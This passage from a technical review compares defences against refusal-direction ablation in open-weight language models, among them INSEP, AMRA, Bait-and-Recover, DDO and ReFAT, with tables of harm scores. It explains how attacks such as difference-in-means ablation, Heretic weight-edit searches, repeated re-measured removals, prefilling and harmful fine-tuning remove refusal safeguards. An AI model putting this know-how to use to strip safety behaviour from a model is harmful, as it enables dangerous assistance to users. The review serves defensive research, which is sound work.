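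| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 → 7.20 | −16.01 → −1.31 | 74.1 → 69.3 | 56.2 → 33.6 |

The gains after ablation are 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 on Gemma-2-9B. The paper does not define the scale, but if the scores are log-odds, as the circuit-breaker results suggested, the undefended Llama-3-8B's score of 5.69 after ablation means a refusal probability above 99%. Ablation would then have barely affected that model, although other papers report breaking it on 85% or more of requests. A gain of 2.16 points against such a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

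The Gemma-2-9B improvement is more meaningful. On the same reading, the chance of a refusal rises from practically zero to about 21%, though the attacked model would still comply most of the time. The paper also reports harmful-answer rates of 1–2% for these models, but those rates were apparently measured before ablation, since the undefended Gemma-2-9B is among the models. The paper therefore contains no direct count of how often an attacked AMRA model gives harmful help.

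Llama-3-8B loses little ability, but Gemma-2-9B loses 22.6 points on GSM8K. Truong attributes this loss to the settings found by the search for Gemma, which replace four directions in each matrix instead of one. AlphaSteer, a method that steers activations towards refusal, reached a higher score after ablation on Gemma (0.88), but its GSM8K score was even lower, at 16.8. In a later test on other models, Brugere and colleagues found that AMRA's replies were often incoherent.

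### Bait-and-Recover

Gao and colleagues train pairs of small adapters and merge them into the weights. The first adapter, called the bait, is in one layer's MLP. On harmful prompts, its output opposes the refusal direction, so the activations after that layer differ less between harmful and harmless prompts. The second adapter, in the next layer, brings the residual stream back close to its original state. The loss for restoring the stream does not update the bait, because the easiest way to reduce that loss would be to erase the bait. The method repeats this through the middle and later layers.

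On Qwen3-4B, the bait reduced a measure of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by 25–46%, depending on the layer, so an attacker can still see much of that separation.

Gao and colleagues tested the defence with an automated search over 200 candidate edits. They recorded the lowest refusal rate among the edits that kept the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence of at most 0.10. The average of this rate across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models rose from 16.25% without the defence to 71.75% with it. MMLU scores barely changed, though the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, lost 3.9 points on an instruction-following test.

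The benefit depends on how much change the attacker will accept. With a limit of 0.05, the defended Qwen3-4B did worse than the undefended one: its lowest refusal rate was 78%, compared with 97%. With a limit of 1.0, the average for the defended models fell to 54%, still far above the 3.75% for the undefended models. Gao and colleagues tested only a search that used the ordinary difference in means, which is the estimate that the bait trains against.

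## INSEP: making harmful and benign prompts overlap along the refusal direction

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, weakens the difference between harmful and benign activations at every layer, whereas *Bait-and-Recover* weakens it at one layer and restores it at the next. Training makes the activations for the two kinds of prompt overlap along the difference in their means, while other loss terms preserve the model's replies. An attacker who subtracts one mean from the other then gets a short vector that carries little information about refusal.

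Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal, ART and DDO, INSEP does not simulate an ablation during training, so its loss does not directly require the model to refuse after losing a direction. Its premise is that if harmful and benign prompts hardly differ along a direction, removing that direction will leave refusal intact. This seems to work fairly well, since INSEP had the best average score of the seven defences compared in its paper.

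### Measuring the overlap

Let p be the component of an activation along r̂, measured at the last token of the prompt. INSEP's measure of separability is

separability = (mean p, harmful − mean p, benign)² / (variance of p, harmful + variance of p, benign)

The numerator is the squared gap between the two classes, and the denominator measures how much prompts vary within each class. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering the ratio by shrinking its activations. Halving all the activations would halve the gap, but the ratio would stay the same.

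At layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, the gap starts at 2.13 and the standard deviation within each class at 0.39. After the usual 150 training steps they are 0.09 and 1.33. If both classes have the same variance, the separability is

before: 2.13² / (2 × 0.39²) ≈ 14.9

after: 0.09² / (2 × 1.33²) ≈ 0.002

The next table shows these quantities during a longer training run, averaged over four repetitions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

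| Training steps | Gap | Standard deviation | Separability | AUC along r̂ | AUC along the best linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 14.9 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.596 | 1.000 |
| 150 | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.002 | 0.584 | 0.998 |
| 900 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.003 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

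Training mainly closes the gap at first, and later also spreads the prompts out along the direction. Closing the gap has the larger effect overall, because it alone would have reduced the separability to 0.03, while widening the spread alone would have left it at 1.3.

Brugere and colleagues describe the AUC along r̂ as near chance, reporting 0.488 in their main test. Three other measurements, on separately trained models, range from 0.533 to 0.594, so a little information about harmfulness often remains. They also report that the distance between the class means drops by two orders of magnitude, but this is the squared distance, which falls from 5.06 to 0.05, so the distance itself falls about tenfold.

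If the classes had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the gap at 150 steps would give an AUC of about 0.52 instead of 0.584. The distributions probably still differ in shape. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean. For example, if all benign prompts sit at 0, nine tenths of the harmful ones at 1 and the rest at −9, both means are 0 but the AUC is 0.9.

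### One training step

Each step starts with 128 harmful and 128 benign prompts. The harmful prompts come from a pool of about 5,000, which combines prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench with paraphrases and translations into another language and back. The benign prompts are ordinary instructions. The method then picks the 64 prompts from each class that make the two classes easiest to tell apart, so that training concentrates on the prompts that would give an attacker the clearest signal.

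INSEP first has to choose an axis. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 coordinates, far more than the number of prompts in the batch, so some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups of prompts. INSEP whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the benign mean. Each prompt then has a single coordinate on that axis.

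The most extreme prompts are not always the most separable. Suppose the benign prompts have values 0, 1 and 2, the harmful ones have values 3, 4 and 9, and the method must choose two from each class. Choosing 4 and 9 gives a large gap between the classes but also a large variance, so the separability is at most 5.5. Choosing 3 and 4, with 0 and 1, gives 18. The best choice from each class is always a run of neighbouring values. Each class has 65 such runs, so the method can find the exact optimum by checking 4,225 pairs of runs instead of some 10³⁷ subsets of each class.

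INSEP then computes the difference in means on the selected prompts and measures the separability at every layer. By default, the loss uses only the layer with the highest separability. The gradient treats r̂ as fixed, which limited ART but matters little here. The gap between the two means along r̂ equals the full distance between them, and no other direction has a larger gap, so turning r̂ slightly would barely change the gap. Reducing it therefore moves the means closer together.

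The full loss is

loss = 4 · (separability / its starting value) + 4 · refusal loss + 2 · compliance loss + 2 · prefilling loss

The last three terms preserve the model's behaviour:

- The refusal loss keeps the undefended model's own refusals likely on the harmful prompts that it refused.
- The compliance loss does the same for its answers to benign prompts.
- The prefilling loss trains the same refusals after an opening that agrees to help, which the method draws afresh each time from a pool of 86.

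Training excludes prompts the undefended model handled wrongly, so it should not add refusals that the model never had. It updates only a low-rank adapter.

Brugere and colleagues argue that refusal must then depend on structure that projecting out the estimated direction cannot remove. This is plausible for the direction the attacker estimates, but another single direction may still matter. Suppose half of the harmful prompts sit at 3 along some axis and half at −3, with the benign ones at 0. Harmful and benign prompts have the same mean along this axis, so the difference in means does not point along it, but a model could still refuse whenever a prompt lies far from 0. Removing the axis would then stop the refusals. The growing spread in the table is at least compatible with this arrangement. INSEP may therefore work partly by making the difference in means miss an important direction.

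The attacker still finds much the same direction each time, but removing it no longer reduces refusals much. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from separate sets of 300 prompts, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.99 in the undefended model. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02.

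### The difference from concept erasure

Linear concept erasure also aims to bring class means together. It removes a concept from a model's activations so that no linear classifier can detect it, for example to keep a classifier from relying on gender. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, LEACE, and proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean. The result covers any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, but not the AUC, which can still differ from 0.5.

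LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x)

W whitens the activation, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The method then subtracts the result from the original activation. With two classes, such as harmful and benign, P projects onto a single direction.

Ordinary ablation also makes the two means equal, and Belrose and colleagues list an earlier method of this kind among those their theorem covers. Applying concept erasure to refusal would therefore achieve much of what the attacker wants. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), a later paper on LEACE and its extensions, warns that closely related methods can bypass safety training.

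INSEP also moves the means together, but the model keeps refusing harmful prompts. Erasure edits the activations of a trained model, whose later layers still depend on the removed signal. INSEP closes the gap gradually during training, while its other losses penalise the model if it stops refusing harmful prompts or answering benign ones, so the model has to keep the distinction in some other form. The means also never become exactly equal, so the theorem does not rule out a linear classifier that can still tell the prompts apart.

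### A direction that separates the prompts without controlling refusal

One such classifier uses the whitened direction, Σ⁻¹(mean harmful − mean benign), where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. On the defended Llama-3.2-1B, this direction separates harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.488 for the difference in means.

Both can be true because even a tiny gap between the class means can separate the prompts if they vary much less than that in the same direction. Suppose the means differ by (0.09, 0.04), with standard deviations of 1.33 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The difference in means points mostly along the first coordinate, where the gap is small relative to the spread. In the second coordinate the gap is four times the standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.998. Multiplying the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ gives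 more weight to directions with little variation, so the result points almost entirely along the second coordinate.

If harmful and benign prompts remain almost perfectly separable, an attacker could perhaps ablate the direction that separates them better. Brugere and colleagues tested this by ablating each direction at the same layer, with the same strength and prompts.

| Model | Direction removed | AUC along it | Harm score after removal |
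|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

Removing the whitened direction from the INSEP model leaves a harm score of only 0.036. The same attack raises the undefended model's score from 0.08 to about 0.40, so the test is fair. But even in the undefended model, ablating the direction that better separates harmful from benign prompts is the less effective attack.

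Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how this can happen. They studied how language models represent whether a statement is true, but the same geometry applies here. Suppose harmful activations differ from benign ones by (4, 0), and the model uses the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse. The prompt's topic also shifts activations along (1, 1), whether the prompt is harmful or not, which adds noise to the first coordinate. A classifier does better using the first coordinate minus the second, because shifts along (1, 1) cancel out. The classifier's direction, (1, −1)/√2, is at 45 degrees to the direction that controls refusal. Projecting it out turns (4, 0) into (2, 2), so half of the difference in the first coordinate remains.

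A classifier can use anything that correlates with the label, but ablation only works if later layers use what it removes. Marks and Tegmark tested whether directions that separate true statements from false ones also affect a model's output, by shifting activations along them to make the model treat false statements as true. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model became as confident in the false statement as in a true one. On LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, scored 0.13, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. On LLaMA-2-70B the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

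Similarly, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical information from the language model BERT and found that how well a classifier could detect a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. For refusal, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two equally accurate classifiers and found that one had only half the causal effect of the other.

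Brugere and colleagues conclude that the whitened direction tracks the content of the prompt rather than refusal. It already separates harmful from benign prompts at the first layer of the undefended model, before much of the computation that determines refusal can have happened. Their conclusion makes sense, since a question about burglary and a request for a recipe differ in vocabulary and topic.

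A model can represent that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in certain layers, with a similar pattern in five model families.

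The separation is incomplete, though. Zhao and colleagues also found that pushing along the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so recognising harm does affect refusal. This must also be true in an INSEP model, or the model could not refuse the right prompts. The way recognising harm affects refusal may vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depended on harm in two of the four models it examined and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. Brugere and colleagues removed the whitened direction only from Llama-3.2-1B, so the test is worth repeating on larger models from other families.

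The test result of 0.036 shows that this particular direction is a poor target, but not that the INSEP model refuses without using any linear difference between harmful and benign prompts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing one direction does not show whether a model needs the information, because a new classifier can often recover it from what is left. In the topic example, the class means still differ by (2, 2) after the removal.

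A smaller problem is that the figures in the table are probably at the favourable end. Ordinary ablation of the same defended model produced a harm score of 0.032 here and 0.084 in the main evaluation, though both are low.

### An attacker with different prompts

INSEP makes harmful and benign prompts overlap on the prompts it trains on, but an attacker may estimate the refusal direction from other prompts. Brugere and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on Llama-3.2-1B with a direction estimated from CatQA, which shares no prompts with the training pools. The AUC along this direction was 0.65, so the overlap did not carry over completely. The attack still failed, with a harm score of 0.033 compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

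This is encouraging, particularly because they also score harm on CatQA, so the attacker's prompts were closer than usual to the test questions. That should help the attack, if anything. But one extra collection and one small model are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that robustness "does not depend on the attacker's corpus". The collection might also matter more in combination with other choices, since harm does rise when the attacker searches over token positions.

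The result also complicates the paper's account of why INSEP works. If a low AUC protected the model, an increase from 0.488 to 0.65 should have made the attack at least slightly more successful, but it made no measurable difference. The AUC may matter only at higher values. Or training may protect the model by moving refusal away from the old direction as it closes the gap.

### What each part of the loss contributes

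Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method missing. They summarise each version with a composite score:

composite = (1 − average harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of the MMLU score retained

Average harm covers five attacks, of which the table shows three. Heretic is an automated tool that searches for the most effective ablation settings.

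| Version | Harm, ablation | Harm, Heretic | Harm, prefilling | Directness | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 98.7% | 0.471 |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 99.5% | 0.878 |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 98.6% | 0.856 |
| No refusal loss | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.008 | 98.5% | 0.798 |
| No prefilling loss | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 | 98.9% | 0.774 |
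| No separability loss | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 99.2% | 0.705 |
| No separability loss, random choice | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 99.4% | 0.692 |
| No compliance loss | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 57.7% | 0.486 |
| No compliance or refusal loss | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 58.8% | 0.469 |

Among the versions that still work properly, those without the separability loss do worst, which is the best evidence that reducing separability matters. However, the version with neither the separability loss nor the careful choice of prompts already lowers harm under ablation from 0.801 to 0.430, about half of the total improvement. This reduction comes only from training the model on its own refusals and answers, some of which follow an agreeing opening.

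Selecting the prompts carefully seems to add little. Choosing prompts and layers at random lowers the composite by 0.022, which is within the variation between training runs. Harm under ablation doubles, but from a very low level, and Heretic is slightly less effective against the random version. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same full method, trained separately for the main evaluation, had a harm score of 0.171 under Heretic, compared with 0.076 here.

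The prefilling loss also protects against ablation. Without it, harm under ablation rises from 0.052 to 0.270, while harm under prefilling rises only from 0.022 to 0.062. The loss may help against ablation because it teaches the model to refuse after an agreeing opening, and an ablated model tends to start its replies that way. In DeepRefusal's component tests, by contrast, training with harmful prefixes alone did little against ablation. Adding the prefilling loss to another defence, the reconstructed ReFAT, lowered harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199.

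Dropping the refusal loss does less damage than dropping the separability loss, probably because the prefilling loss still trains the same refusals.

The last two versions have the lowest harm under ablation, but they are broken. Without the compliance loss, nothing rewards the model for answering benign questions, so it can satisfy the other loss terms by refusing more or writing nonsense. On average, only 58% of its replies address the question and 59% are coherent, and it refuses 29% of benign requests. The composite also varied widely between the three training runs, so some runs probably collapsed while others stayed usable.

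Earlier work often used MMLU as the only check on quality, but adding it to the harm score would not fully reveal the problem. On those two measures alone, the version without the compliance loss would rank fourth of the eight, ahead of the version that lacks only the separability loss, even though the latter answers 99% of questions directly.

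## The defences compared under the same attacks and under adaptive attackers

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced the defences, and those papers use different models, prompts, judges and attacks. Two papers allow more direct comparisons. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences against the same five attacks on eight models. Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with six trained defences on Llama-3-8B, using attackers who adapt further to the defended model. Each of these two papers introduces one of the defences it tests and reports good results for that defence.

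### Five attacks on eight models

The eight models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Besides INSEP, the comparison includes ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and Booster, a training method meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times per model, so the averages also reflect variation between training runs. AMRA has no result for Phi-4 because it edits three attention matrices that Phi-4 stores as one.

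Four of the five attacks edit the defended model's weights; the fifth, prefilling, does not. Ordinary ablation removes the difference-in-means direction. Affine editing removes the same direction but adds an offset for the benign average. The multi-direction attack removes a set of directions, each fitted to a different group of harmful activations. Heretic, an automated tool, searches for the most effective combination of layer, direction and strength. The table gives the harm scores, averaged over the models.

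| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Affine editing | Multi-direction | Heretic | Prefilling | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| AMRA | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.162 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.352 |
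| Booster | 0.353 | 0.387 | 0.229 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Undefended | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 |

INSEP has the lowest mean score, about a sixth of the undefended models' mean. ReFAT has a higher mean than the undefended models, which conflicts with the ReFAT paper.

The ranking of the defences depends heavily on which attack is used. Latent adversarial training beats INSEP under affine editing and prefilling, but barely improves on the undefended models under ordinary ablation. Removing several directions was no more effective on average than removing one, even against circuit breakers, which earlier work had broken by removing several.

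Ordinary ablation can also make an undefended model look robust. The undefended Phi-4 has a harm score of only 0.097 under ordinary ablation, but 0.840 under Heretic.

### The composite score for Qwen2.5-7B

Brugere and colleagues rank the defences by the same composite score as in their tests of INSEP's loss, with the retained share of the MMLU score capped at 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks average 0.0754. Its lowest quality measure is the share of benign requests it doesn't refuse, 93.6%, and its MMLU score is no lower than the undefended model's:

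INSEP: (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865

AMRA has even less harm on this model, with an average of 0.0632. But only 53.8% of its replies are coherent and 52.7% address the question, and it retains about 85% of the MMLU score:

AMRA: (1 − 0.0632) × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.419

The paper reports 0.864 and 0.416 because it scores each training run separately and then averages the scores. AMRA's three runs varied widely (standard error 0.197), so some probably produced a much better model than others. AMRA draws its aliases at random, so a developer could make several versions and release the best.

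Averaging harm over attacks suits a question about coverage, but an attacker can try all five and keep the one that works. The paper therefore also computes a worst-case composite, which replaces the average harm with the highest. These are the averages over all the models:

| Defence | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
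| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP leads by more in the worst case than on average, because no single attack does much better than the others against it. Its weakest result is on Mistral-7B, where its harm scores range from 0.231 to 0.373 and its composite score of 0.629 is barely above ART's 0.614. On Phi-4 it resists every attack but refuses 22% of benign requests, while the undefended model refuses 10%.

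### How fair the grid is to the other defences

Brugere and colleagues have an interest in INSEP's success, and several of their choices favour it. They chose INSEP's training prompts by comparing alternatives on Llama-3.2-1B under their own attack suite, whereas they mostly ran the other defences with the published settings.

ART's published learning rate is for training all the weights, and Brugere and colleagues note that it under-trains the small adapter they used instead. They found better rates for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B but kept the published one for the other six models. ART lowers mean harm from 0.55 to 0.20 on the two models with adjusted rates, but only from 0.48 to 0.40 on the other six. Its overall mean harm of 0.352 therefore probably understates how effective it can be.

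ART keeps harm low on Llama-3.2-1B, but a third of the replies don't address the question. Brugere and colleagues followed up on each of 163 evasive replies to harmful requests by either asking the model to continue or repeating the original prompt. None of the new replies was harmful, and 159 repeated the earlier reply word for word.

Other defences have similar problems with their settings. Circuit breakers leave the harm scores of both Qwen models almost unchanged, which suggests that the default training barely affected the models. The default settings for latent adversarial training perturb layers as high as 30, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so some of the target layers must have been changed or dropped. The resulting model refused most benign requests.

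Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings for five of the defences, using 100 training runs each on Qwen2.5-7B. They judged each version by its quality and its resistance to affine editing and prefilling, but not to the other three attacks. They then reported the three highest-ranked versions of each defence. The worst-case figures below are calculated from their reported harm and quality scores, and the table shows the version of each defence with the best composite score.

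| Defence, after the search | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.949 | 0.93 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.743 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.730 | 0.51 |
| ReFAT | 0.398 | 0.26 |

The paper names circuit breakers as the best competitor, but under ordinary ablation that model has a harm score of 0.824, slightly higher than the undefended model's. AMRA is the stronger competitor in the worst case, with a highest harm score of 0.025. Its main weaknesses are that 17% of its replies don't address the question and that it retains only 90% of the MMLU score. INSEP's other two versions have worst-case composites of 0.63 and 0.66, below AMRA's. INSEP still has the best single version, but its advantage over a well-tuned AMRA is smaller and less certain than the default results suggest. Each of these versions comes from a single training run.

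The choice of attacks may also help INSEP. Ordinary ablation, affine editing and the multi-direction attack use the same cached activations, and Heretic also builds on the difference in means. INSEP's training targets the difference in means directly, and another part of its loss covers prefilling. Averaging over these five attacks therefore counts INSEP's success against one kind of estimate several times.

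The attacker's prompts also come from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts. The CatQA test showed no sign that this helped the defence, but the test covered only ordinary ablation of Llama-3.2-1B at the usual token position.

### An attacker who searches token positions

INSEP makes the activations for harmful and benign prompts overlap at the last token of the prompt, which is also where the main grid measures the refusal direction. But the original ablation attack by Arditi and colleagues tried several token positions, so an attacker can do the same without special knowledge of INSEP.

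Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP against an adaptive attacker on Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary ablation with a direction from any one of the last five positions produced harm scores between 0.027 and 0.128, while the undefended model scored between 0.290 and 0.763. INSEP did worse when the attacker could choose the layer and position together and use the best of ordinary ablation, affine editing and the multi-direction attack. The highest harm score was then 0.328, compared with 0.146 for the same three attacks at the last position alone.

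| Model | Composite under the three attacks | Highest harm score |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP trained on five positions | 0.671 | 0.133 |
| INSEP trained on the last position | 0.667 | 0.328 |
| ART | 0.423 | 0.538 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Undefended | 0.263 | 0.795 |

Training INSEP on all five positions lowers the highest harm score to 0.133 but takes 500 training steps instead of 150. The composites are nearly equal despite the lower harm, which suggests a loss of quality. With harm no higher than 0.133 on average, the safety factor is at least 0.867, so the rest of the composite can be at most about 0.671 / 0.867 ≈ 0.77. In the main grid, the ordinary INSEP model reaches 0.91 on the same measure. The version trained on five positions must therefore refuse more benign requests, give worse replies or have lost general knowledge. The paper accurately describes the composite as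 maintained, but that description leaves out this trade-off.

### An attacker who measures again after each removal

Muhamed and colleagues tested a more persistent attacker on Llama-3-8B. After removing one direction at every layer, this attacker measures the difference in means again with the removal in place and removes what is left. It can repeat this measurement and removal up to eight times. The attack needs no training and takes less than 20 minutes on one GPU.

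They also measured conversation quality with MT-Bench after every removal. RepBend, one of the trained defences, reshapes the model's activations on harmful content while preserving those on benign content. The DDO model here has eight groups of decoys, unlike the version in the main results. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the MT-Bench score.

| Defence | After one removal | At the highest success rate | Removals needed |
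|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73%, 7.47 | 73%, 7.47 | 1 |
| RepBend | 4%, 4.00 | 58%, 6.62 | 7 |
| ReFAT | 3%, 2.46 | 60%, 3.46 | 7 |
| DDO, eight groups | 0%, 7.96 | 65%, 6.17 | 5 |
| Circuit breakers | 0%, 5.40 | 75%, 7.11 | 3 |

After one removal, all four defences seem to work. With enough further removals, the attacker succeeds on at least 58% of requests against each defence, compared with 73% for the undefended model.

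The differences between 58%, 60% and 65% are too small to rank the defences. The results are also erratic, since the undefended model's success rate falls from 73% to 34% after four removals and then rises to 69%. A single judge scored these replies. A separately tuned version of DDO reached 75%, but by then its MT-Bench score had dropped to 2.95.

The quality scores separate the defences better. Three removals undo circuit breakers and leave a model almost as good as the undefended one is after a single removal. Breaking DDO or RepBend lowers the model's quality more. ReFAT's score never rises above 4.40, so this attack doesn't produce a good uncensored model from it.

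The MT-Bench scores also help explain the 1.2% success rate that Xie and colleagues found when they ablated a circuit-breaker model's own refusal direction. Here a similar attack succeeds 0% of the time and MT-Bench falls from 7.73 to 5.40, so damage to the model seems to be part of the reason for the low success rate. A second removal brings the score back up to 7.19 and raises the success rate to 32%.

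Against DDO, measuring again between removals seems to matter more than the number of removals. When an attacker removed eight directions at once from a version with eight decoy groups, the attack succeeded on 8% of requests. An attack that made five removals, with a new measurement after each, succeeded on 65%. This fits the idea that removing some directions weakens the decoys, so the next measurement shows the real refusal signal more clearly.

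### An automated search for a better weight edit

Muhamed and colleagues also ran Heretic on the defended Llama-3-8B models and recorded the most successful of 200 candidate edits. This comparison includes Triplet, which trains the model to separate harmful and benign activations by comparing examples, and a version of Triplet with adversarial perturbations. The last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts each model answered before the attack.

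| Defence | Standard ablation succeeds | Heretic succeeds | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0%* | 98.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Adversarial Triplet | 7.7% | 30.0%* | 96.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |

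*The edit also changed the model's behaviour on benign prompts considerably.

A defence's performance against standard ablation poorly predicts its performance against Heretic, the harder test. Six of the seven defences keep the success rate of standard ablation below 8%, but Heretic's success rate against those six ranges from 1.3% to 85.3%. Standard ablation succeeds least often against circuit breakers, but Heretic succeeds more often against them than against RepBend or DDO.

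DDO lowers Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18.0%, a large improvement for a method that doesn't retrain the model. But the 18.0% and the 65% under repeated removal come from different versions of DDO. Heretic succeeds 22.7% of the time against the version with eight decoy groups, again with considerable changes on benign prompts. Repeated Heretic runs vary by about 3 points, so DDO's lead over circuit breakers is modest.

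RepBend does best among the defences whose attacked models still behave normally, and has the lowest worst-case figure under repeated removal. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many parameters, which makes it harder to edit out. But RepBend's protection may be specific to Llama-3. When Muhamed and colleagues trained it on other models, standard ablation succeeded on 24.8% of requests for Qwen3-8B and 81.0% for Mistral-7B, compared with 86.3% for the undefended Mistral-7B.

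### Fine-tuning the ablation defences

None of the defences in Brugere and colleagues' grid withstands even 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers compared each defended Llama-3.2-1B's harm score after this fine-tuning with its score after the most damaging weight edit.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Most damaging ablation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
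| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.004 |

INSEP's 0.717 is practically the same as the undefended model's 0.727, and four of the seven defences do slightly worse than no defence. One of the four is Booster, which is designed to resist fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues similarly found that ART did not change the success rate of a milder fine-tuning attack on a larger Llama model.

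Brugere and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of the main grid because it doesn't distinguish the defences, which is reasonable for a benchmark of ablation attacks. But for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the fine-tuning result may be the most important in the paper. INSEP stops attackers who rely on ablation, but anyone able and willing to fine-tune the model gets about as much harmful help as they would without the defence.

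### Why the papers disagree, above all on ReFAT

Three papers tested some of the same defences on Llama-3-8B. These are the attack success rates, with directions estimated on the defended model where the paper makes that clear:

| Defence | Yu and colleagues, ablation | Xie and colleagues, ablation | Muhamed and colleagues, ablation | Muhamed and colleagues, Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.3% | 92.5% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
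| Circuit breakers | not tested | 1.2% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | not tested | 4.4% | 85.3% |

The choice of attack matters most for ReFAT. On the same defended model, the standard attack succeeds 4.4% of the time and Heretic succeeds 85.3% of the time. The standard attack changes activations while the model runs, and Heretic edits weights. These two methods are equivalent when they remove the same directions everywhere, so the gap must come mainly from what Heretic removes and how strongly. The standard attack removes a direction completely at every layer. Heretic can remove less, and it searches for edits that barely change the model's replies to benign prompts.

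The standard attack, a single ablation, lowers ReFAT's MT-Bench score from 7.37 to 2.46, so the attack's low success rate seems partly to reflect a model that no longer answers properly. This fits the earlier suspicion that ReFAT models learn to refuse even benign requests when a direction is missing. The MT-Bench score alone doesn't show whether the model is refusing everything or producing nonsense, but either would explain why a gentler edit works so much better.

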